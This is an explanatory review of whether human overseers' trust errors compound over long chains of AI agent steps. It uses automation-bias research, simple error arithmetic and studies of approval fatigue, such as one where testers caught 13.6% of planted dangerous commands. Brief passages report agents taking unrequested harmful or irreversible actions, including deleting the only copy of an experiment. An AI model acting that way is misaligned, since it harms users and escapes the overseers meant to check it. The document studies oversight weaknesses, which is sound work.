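# Do human trust errors compound across long chains of AI-assisted decisions?

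## What is a trust error, and what would it mean for trust errors to compound?

A person who supervises an AI system decides whether to accept each output. A trust error is accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one. Many people now make these decisions in long chains, where each accepted output is used to produce the next. Their errors might simply add up, cause further errors, or be caught and corrected later. Most research on trust in automation concerns single decisions, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

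Suppose a company in Chicago wants to move its billing system to a new database. It gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands over many steps. The agent takes fifty steps, and an engineer checks the result after each one. She is the overseer, the person responsible for accepting, rejecting or correcting AI outputs. The fifty steps form a chain, a series of AI-assisted steps in which later steps build on outputs accepted earlier. At step 7, the agent writes a function that converts the dates on old invoices. The function treats them as universal time, but the old system stored local time, so an invoice issued just after midnight on February 1 shows up in January. The engineer reads the function, sees nothing odd and approves it.

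### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual vocabulary for what she has done comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is what the person actually does with the system. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since workload, time and self-confidence also play a part. The engineer may have doubted step 7 and approved it anyway, because a proper check would have taken an hour and the release was due that evening. A log of approvals therefore records reliance, and a trust error, despite its name, shows up in what the overseer did, regardless of how much she trusted the system.

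Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

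An overseer needs trust that is accurate for individual steps as well as on average. Suppose the agent gets 48 of its fifty steps right and the engineer believes exactly that. Her trust is accurate overall, but it doesn't help her find the two bad steps. She lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. They also describe specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of a system. An engineer with plenty of both might accept routine file edits without close review but read every line that touches a date. For a chain of decisions, then, calibrated trust means trust that matches how reliable the AI is on the case at hand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, describes the corresponding behaviour as the ability to tell correct AI advice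 from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust is accepting a wrong output, and under-trust is rejecting a right one. Under-trust can also do harm in a chain, though it looks safer. If the engineer sends back a correct function at step 12, the agent has to write another, which may contain an error. She may well accept that error because the new function seems to answer her complaint. She may also abandon a correct result and leave later steps to work around the gap. If 48 of fifty steps are correct and she rejects one in eight of those, she orders six rounds of needless rework.

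For this reason, a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check detects, means little by itself. An overseer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but never finishes the job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that a test must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

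*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that counted both kinds of error, rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice, and participants made both in the same session. The AI advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, and in about two-thirds of those overrides the advice had been right. They overrode only about 39% of the wrong advice. Changing the interface did not help much, because people accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong. Between two of the versions, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

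### Automation bias and its two forms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. The engineer commits an error of commission if she lets the agent delete a table as "unused" while the log on her screen shows programs reading from it. She commits an error of omission if the agent reports that the transfer had no errors and she never looks at the row counts, which are 200 short.

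Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty undergraduates sat one at a time at a simplified flight display. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when the aircraft passed marked points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, and half had only the instruments. The experimenters told the aided students that the instruments were always accurate but the aid was not.

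The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid followed these instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six (about 65%), and only one student never did. The 65% has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. The omission result is cleaner because both groups faced the same events and only the aid differed.

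Students who had the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events (88.67, against 83.68 for those without it). They underestimated how often it announced events, putting the rate at about 81% on average when it was 94%, yet they relied on it too much. Lee and See describe this gap between attitude and behaviour. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

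Pilots have made such errors too, not only undergraduates earning course credit. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots indicated that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### How large are trust errors with AI advice?

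Nobody has a single number for the size of automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants but gave no pooled effect size, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a pooled estimate. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin lesions, deepfakes and hotel reviews, in which the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

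Those rates make under-trust a bigger problem than over-trust. People rejected a correction they needed in roughly 14 of every 100 cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in fewer than three. In about ten more, the person and the AI both started out wrong, so no disagreement prompted the person to check again. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar pattern: both at the United States Military Academy and among the general public, people discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice (an error of commission).

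Other experiments suggest nearly the opposite. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, set reasoning puzzles and offered some participants a chatbot that the experimenters had secretly primed to answer some puzzles wrongly. In the first of their three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those who had one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence by 11.7 percentage points, and their confidence did not reliably fall as faulty answers increased.

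Expertise only partly protects people from trust errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

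Much of the conflict probably comes from whether people have their own answer before they see the AI's. In the pooled reanalysis, people who disagreed with the AI already had an answer, and had to give it up to accept the AI's. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before they had worked anything out. An engineer approving step 7 has seldom written her own version of the function, so she is more like Shaw and Nave's participants, and more likely to over-trust the agent than to under-trust it. This is an inference from experiments on puzzles and images, none of which involved approving an agent's work.

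The experiments agree that people only weakly distinguish good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave's participants followed right answers 92.7% of the time, 13 points more often than wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a form of AI help on questions where the model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, a gap of 16 points. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the gap works out to about 11 points. An overseer with perfectly calibrated trust would show a gap of 100. People who distinguish poorly can still benefit overall, because the advice is usually good. In a meta-analysis of 15 studies, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) found that help from language models raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In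 a chain, though, it also matters where the remaining errors go.

### Three things that "compound" can mean

An accepted error is a wrong output that has passed its check and entered the chain. People who say that such errors compound may mean any of three things.

People who say that trust errors compound may mean only that they accumulate. Accepted errors add up with the number of steps, while the risk per step stays the same. For example, the engineer might miss the error in the date function at step 7 and an unrelated wrong permission on a backup folder at step 33. A longer chain holds more errors for the same reason that a longer book holds more misprints, and simple formulas predict how many.

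In the stronger, strict sense of compounding, earlier accepted errors or approvals make later errors more likely or more harmful. At step 20 the agent writes tests for the billing code and takes the expected values from the faulty date function, so the tests pass. At step 31 the monthly totals don't match the old reports, and the agent adds an adjustment that forces them to match. The engineer approves both. The adjustment is a knock-on error, a new error that arises because she accepted an earlier one. Errors can also compound if a long series of approvals makes the engineer check less carefully (approval fatigue). And the harm can grow even if the number of errors stays the same. The date function takes ten minutes to fix at step 8, but by step 50 two dozen other outputs may depend on it.

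The third process is later correction, the discovery and repair of an accepted error at a later step. The mismatch at step 31 could instead have led the engineer back to the date function. Correction can occur alongside either of the other processes. Even if errors cause further errors, correction might remove them faster than new ones appear, leaving few at the end of the chain.

A rising count of errors could come from accumulation, from compounding, or from later steps being harder. To separate these, an experimenter could give the same job to many overseers, put the faulty date function into the chain at step 7 for half of them and a correct one for the rest, and count the new errors each group accepts from step 8 onward. Compounding would show up as a higher count in the group with the faulty function. To test whether approvals themselves make overseers less likely to catch errors, the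 experimenter could show the same wrong output to some overseers early in the chain and to others late, and compare the catch rates. Later correction is the easiest to observe, by counting how many of the planted errors remain at step 50 and recording how much work it took to remove the rest.

The standard study cannot show any of this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session, with a median of 30 trials, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Ten studies gave such feedback in at least some conditions, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Reading thirty mammograms in a row is also not a chain of decisions, because misreading the ninth does not change the tenth.

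Evidence about the links between steps comes from three other settings. Coding agents produce long series of actions for people to approve, as in the billing example. In analysis pipelines, a researcher lets an AI system clean data, choose variables and fit models, and each small choice affects the next. In layered review, a second person or system checks what the first one passed. How well this works depends largely on the dependence between checks, which is the degree to which the second tends to miss what the first missed. Layered review is also a building block of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

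## What does simple arithmetic predict for a long chain?

Arithmetic shows how much each of these processes matters over a long chain and what an experiment would have to measure to tell them apart. The numbers in the examples are hypothetical.

### Errors that only add up

Let e be the chance that an output from the agent is wrong, and d the overseer's catch rate. An error enters the chain only if the agent makes it and the overseer misses it, so the chance of an accepted error at each step is

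u = e(1 − d).

Suppose that whenever the overseer catches an error she gets a correct output in its place, and that nothing at one step affects any other. The chance that a chain of n steps is clean, with no accepted errors at all, is then

(1 − u)ⁿ.

In the billing example, n is 50. Suppose the agent gets 5% of its outputs wrong. If the engineer catches 80% of those errors, u is 1% and she has a 61% chance of ending with a clean chain. If she catches 20%, u is 4% and the chance is 13%. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode about 39% of the wrong advice, and an engineer with that catch rate would have a 21% chance of a clean chain. The average number of accepted errors is n times u, which is 0.5 if she catches 80% and 2 if she catches 20%. Her chance of a clean chain would drop below 50% at step 69 in the first case and at step 17 in the second.

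Only the product of e and (1 − d) matters here. An unchecked agent that is wrong 1% of the time is as safe as one that is wrong 5% of the time with an overseer who catches 80% of its errors. The benefit of a better agent can therefore be lost if people check it less. If e falls from 5% to 2% while the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, u is still 1%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of formula for agents working alone but treats it only as a baseline, partly because real steps are not independent. Dependence between steps can raise the share of clean chains even when the average error rate stays the same. Suppose half of the engineer's jobs are easy and she never accepts an error in them, while u is 2% in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 68% of her chains are clean instead of 61%, because the same number of errors falls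 into fewer chains. A second reviewer would raise d, but by less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### When checking gets worse partway through

The catch rate may fall partway through a chain. Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time over 100 steps. An overseer who catches 90% of errors throughout ends with a clean chain 90% of the time. If her catch rate drops to 50% after step 50, that falls to 74%. An overseer who catches 17% throughout ends with a clean chain 43% of the time. If her catch rate drops to 5% after step 50, that falls only to 41%, even though she has lost more than two-thirds of her catch rate, a larger proportional fall than the first overseer's.

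The number of extra errors that get through equals e, times the fall in the catch rate, times the number of steps after the fall. For the careful overseer that is 0.01 × 0.40 × 50, or 0.2 errors per chain. For the careless one it is 0.01 × 0.12 × 50, or 0.06. If the careless overseer stopped checking altogether after step 50, she would still end with a clean chain 40% of the time, while the careful one would go from 90% to 58%. Even a fall of the same size spoils more of the careful overseer's chains, because more of them were clean to begin with. A fall of 12 points spoils about five of her chains in a hundred, and between two and three of the careless one's. Evidence that people check less carefully over time therefore needs to include their starting catch rate, because if they caught only one error in six to begin with, that low rate caused most of the harm.

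### Knock-on errors and later correction

So far each error has sat quietly where it landed. Call an accepted error live for as long as it remains in the chain. At each step, let every live error cause on average g new accepted errors, and let there be a chance r that someone finds and repairs it. If L is the expected number of live errors, then

L(next) = (1 + g − r)L + u.

The table starts with no live errors and sets u at 0.04, as for the engineer who catches 20%.

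| Knock-on rate g | Correction rate r | Live errors after 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 8.4 | 104 |

Live errors grow geometrically only if g exceeds r. If r is larger, they level off near u/(r − g), however long the chain gets. If the two rates are equal, errors add up as if neither process existed. A chain can therefore compound in the strict sense and still end with fewer errors than plain accumulation would leave. With g at 0.15 and r at 0.10, live errors eventually double about every 14 steps. The figure of 104 errors in a 100-step job is not a realistic forecast, because the formula has no ceiling and a real billing system would visibly fail long before reaching that number.

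The overseer's checking also affects g, since knock-on errors have to get past her too. Suppose each live error leads the agent to produce 0.1875 more wrong outputs per step. If an engineer catches 20% of them, g is 0.15, which is more than r, and she ends the fifty steps with 8.4 live errors. If she catches 80%, g is under 0.04 and u is 0.01, and she ends with about 0.15 live errors. This assumes knock-on errors are as easy to catch as others, which is doubtful given the passing tests at step 20 of the billing example.

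### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

The first formula assumes that e is the same at every step. Data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, bear on this assumption. METR gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human needs, and records how often the agents succeed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that success on METR's 170 tasks roughly fits a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would take. This is the formula for a clean chain, with minutes in place of steps and no overseer. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, this was 59 minutes, or a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with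 a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

The data fit a constant failure rate only loosely. Such a rate implies that the longest task an agent can finish 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as the longest it can finish half the time, but the ratio in METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25. Ord still took the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting their own mistakes, but the graph also pooled people of different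 ability, which would produce a similar curve.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task, and the risk seemed to fall for every AI model and faster still for humans. If that were right, long chains would be safer than the simple formula suggests, because an agent that got through the early steps would be more likely to get through the later ones. Estimates for very high reliability remained uncertain, since two curves that fitted the data about equally well differed by a factor of 20 in the length of task they predicted an agent could finish 99% of the time.

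The falling risk may reflect only a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk at every step and the other half 10%. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After twenty steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 2.2%, although no task has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of success against task length, however precise, can rule out a risk that rises within each task.

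Running the same task several times gives more information, because when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao used this to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of falling risk. For all five leading AI models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested rising risk. These results depend on several assumptions, in particular that the first steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one.

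Zhao then tested that assumption, and it failed. Two open-weight reasoning models worked through chains of sums in which each result fed into the next. In the first of four experiments, one model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48. For the other model, on tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave a model the second half of a long task on its own, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. In these tests, then, e depended on n. If an agent behaves like this, an engineer who estimates its error rate on ten-step jobs and uses that rate in the formula for fifty steps will be too optimistic.

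Sums are far from agents' usual work, and the size of the effect may be quite different in that work. But the experiments remove the reason for believing that METR's data show a constant or falling risk. Nobody knows yet whether the risk stays constant or changes.

### Do errors make agents err more?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If an AI model gets each step right with probability p, a small increase in p lets it complete much longer tasks. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can finish half the time, from 69 steps to about 138. They then tested whether p stays constant, using a task so easy that nearly all the models got the first step right. Each model received a dictionary that gave every word a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it got a word, looked up the number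 and added it to a running total. By turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total. The remaining explanation could be either the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at that point if the history had no errors, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy. The researchers called this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

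This is close to the ideal test of knock-on errors, because the experimenters chose how many errors each model saw. It shows that g can be above zero for an agent before any overseer gets involved. But Qwen3 models set to reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Later work makes that exception look narrower. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to a number puzzle and looked only at cases in which they had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Some models recovered and even did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons before answering, still did much worse. Recognising an error is evidently not always enough to escape its influence. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how well models did on the same problems with and without an earlier mistake in view. For GPT-4.1, success without the mistake hardly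 predicted success with it (a correlation of 0.13), so the model could fail even on problems it normally solved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73. Models seem to vary a great deal in how susceptible they are to earlier errors.

Outside the laboratory, errors cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents doing software engineering, computer use and science. For the first two, they had every step labelled right or wrong. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

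The 37-point jump in software engineering can't be read as g, because hard tasks produce runs of errors even if no error causes another, a problem that Wang and colleagues raise about observational studies of this kind. The comparison also covers only the step immediately before, while g concerns every error still live in the chain. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) deals with the first problem by using public records of 22 models, each of which attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times, so it could compare runs of the same model on the same task. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that when a tool call strayed from the usual successful path, the chance that the next call strayed too was 22.7 points higher. Straying isn't always an error, but the link remains when the task and model stay the same.

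Together, the planted errors and the repeated runs are good evidence that agents' errors lead to further errors, but they don't give a value of g for a chain in which a person approves the steps.

### How often do agents put errors right?

Estimates of later correction are more direct. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,403 errors across 1,259 runs. Agents fixed 54.8% of their errors without outside help in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. These corrections typically took two or three steps, though the slowest took 78.

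In these runs, agents mostly fixed an error quickly or never, which doesn't match a constant r. If each live error had a 10% chance of repair at every step, half would be gone after seven steps and nearly all after fifty. A better approximation is to remove the quickly fixed errors from u and set r close to zero for the rest. For the engineer who accepts two errors in fifty steps, with the desktop rate of repair and no knock-on errors, this leaves about 0.9 live errors at the end, compared with 0.4 for a constant r of 0.1. The 0.9 is probably too low, because an error that has already got past an overseer is likely to be harder to notice than average.

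Feedback from the work itself seems to matter more than whether the agent notices its own mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but went on to solve the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error messages, which software agents get and computer-use agents often lack. But agents don't always act on such evidence. In a study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model did the annotation, and the study can't show how often correction works because it sampled only failures. It does show that a mismatch like the one in the monthly totals at step 31 may stay in the record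 without anyone following it up.

The contents of an agent's history can also change the correction rate. Self-conditioning suggests removing mistakes from that history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using mistakes that had already had an effect. They had another AI model take over at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value in a planning task. The new model got 66% of the remaining entries right when a note explained the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. It got 44% right when the history was rewritten to show, falsely, that the agent had saved the right value, compared with 50% when the history was unedited. The note and the rewrite differed in other ways, including who seemed to be speaking, so truthfulness may not explain the whole gap.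 Still, if the billing agent's date function is wrong, a summary saying it is correct would probably make repair less likely.

None of these studies measured g and r in the same chain, and their agents worked without a person approving each step. Whether g exceeds r in supervised work is unknown.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

These formulas count every error equally, whether it is a misspelt comment or a deleted database. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, of which 75% were irreversible. One agent, short of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored its run as a success. For an error like that, r is zero, and a low average number of live errors does not mean the harm is small.

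Wang and colleagues include permanent failure in a small model, also with made-up numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Quick correction helps in this model because it leaves less time for an error to cause permanent failure.

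Some wrong steps don't affect the result, and in those cases the formula for clean chains underestimates the chance of success. The 72% of software runs that succeeded after a mistake include some in which the mistake was harmless and others in which the agent repaired it. In other jobs, a single remaining error is enough to spoil the result. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had fixed all their errors, 20.6% when they had fixed none, and 18.0% when they had fixed only some. Harder tasks may account for part of this, but halving the expected number of remaining errors needn't halve the number of failures.

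This arithmetic also leaves out under-trust, because d only describes what happens to wrong outputs. Suppose the engineer catches 80% of errors but also sends back one correct output in eight, and that 5% of the agent's outputs are wrong, including replacements. The agent now has to produce about 59 outputs to complete fifty steps, compared with 52 if she rejected only wrong ones. Each replacement is another chance to accept an error, so her chance of an error-free chain falls from 59% to 55%. Both are below the original 61%, which assumed that every replacement was correct. In this example, her unnecessary rejections affect the amount of work more than the accuracy. That could change if the extra reviewing tires her and lowers her catch rate.

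## Do people check less carefully as approvals pile up?

A coding agent in its cautious mode asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Someone who works with one all day may answer hundreds of these prompts, and each answer is a check with its own catch rate. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published an experiment that measured this rate.

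### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

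The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", a classifier that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that the classifier let through. Together they would have caught 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

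The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live billing system. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which probably raised the share they caught. A plausible date function with a time-zone error would be harder to catch. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most subscribers. It did not report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked, so the results cover over-trust but not under-trust.

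Each tester saw only one planted command, so 13.6% is an average across people. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or one tester in seven may have read everything while the rest read nothing. The difference matters in a long chain because, in the second case, a seventh of overseers would catch nearly all the errors and the rest would catch none.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with people catching few harmful actions, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and may have been doing different work in each.

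### Does the fall from 17% to 5% show fatigue?

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, which would count as compounding in the strict sense.

Anthropic doesn't say, however, whether it randomised the length of the sessions or the position of the planted command. A tester who approves everything unread will probably reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than one who reads each command. Suppose half the testers always catch 29% of dangerous commands and the other half always catch 5%. The average is 17% early in the sessions, but if only the hasty half get past 50 prompts, it drops to 5% there, although nobody has become less careful. Placing the dangerous command at random in sessions of equal length would have ruled this out. Anthropic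 also gives no margins of error for the two rates and doesn't say how many testers each one covers.

A browser game gives some evidence that is less open to this objection. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 runs in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, and grouped the runs by how many commands the player completed. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end. Fast players can't easily explain that rise, because the runs in each group had the same number of commands. But Wauters points out that players may have rushed in the last seconds, which could explain it. The runs also averaged only about ten decisions, so they provide little evidence about what happens after fifty.

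People therefore probably check less carefully as a session goes on, but how much less is uncertain. This decline may matter less than how poorly they check from the start, as the earlier arithmetic for a careless overseer showed.

### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93% in March. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect overseer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine.

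Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. But plans are also easier to judge than most other approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line, while plans and previews of file edits carry much more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. People may also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% are not necessarily all caught errors.

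Better information helps only if people read it. In Wauters's game, the threat players missed most often was a command called "npm run analyze". They approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the command would send data to an outside server.

Some of the difference between prompts and plans may be deliberate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people checked an agent's work depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. A busy engineer can reasonably study the plan and skim the commands, as long as the dangerous step is visible in the plan. It wouldn't be visible in the billing example, because the planned step, "convert invoice dates", is correct and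 the error is in the function that carries it out.

### Three reasons for a low catch rate

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines with time on a task. A radar operator, for example, tends to miss more faint signals late in a watch than at the start. Salerno and colleagues cite a related finding that people pay less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure. Loss of vigilance could explain a fall in the catch rate during a session, but it can't easily explain why testers caught only 17% early on.

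The low-prevalence effect could make people check less carefully as approvals pile up. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss a target more often when few of the images contain one. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target stop each search sooner. An engineer who has used an agent for months and almost never seen a dangerous command may therefore read the first prompt of the morning as casually as the fiftieth, and taking a break won't fix this.

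Experiments on approving agents' actions show the pattern this effect predicts. In Wauters's game, about 34% of commands were threats, and players caught roughly two-thirds of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved each action stopped about 60% of the seven overreaching actions they saw. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 13.6% of them. But the tasks differed in many other ways. Wauters's players knew they were looking for threats, and the overreaching actions may have been easier or harder to spot than Anthropic's commands. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to vary only how often dangerous commands appear. If rarity explains much of the gap, catch rates in real work could be below 13.6%, since most sessions presumably contain no dangerous command.

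People may also check less carefully because the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through takes an hour to fix. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, a check saves only about 15 seconds, which is less than the minute it takes. Stopping at that point is reasonable unless some errors would do far more damage than an hour's work could fix, such as deleting a customer database.

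Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School tested this idea in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned them an AI system that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, or no AI, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system. They spent more time on each application and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically than recruiters with better AI.

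The random assignment makes this good evidence that people can put in less effort when their AI system is better. But Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their system was, so the experiment doesn't show how people's behavior changes as they learn this from the AI's record. Recruiters could also add their own judgment when picking candidates, while an engineer approving a shell command may have less to add.

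### When does a better agent still leave fewer errors?

A more reliable agent can lower its overseer's catch rate in two of these ways: by making errors rarer and by making each check less worthwhile. Whether more errors then get through depends on the agent's error rate times the share of errors the overseer misses. In the worst case, she stops checking and misses them all. Even then, fewer errors get through than before if the agent's error rate has fallen by a larger percentage than the share of errors she used to catch. That means a drop of more than 13.6% if she caught 13.6% of errors, and more than 80% if she caught 80%. The more errors an overseer used to catch, the more she can lose from a modest improvement in the agent, while almost any improvement helps an overseer who caught very few.

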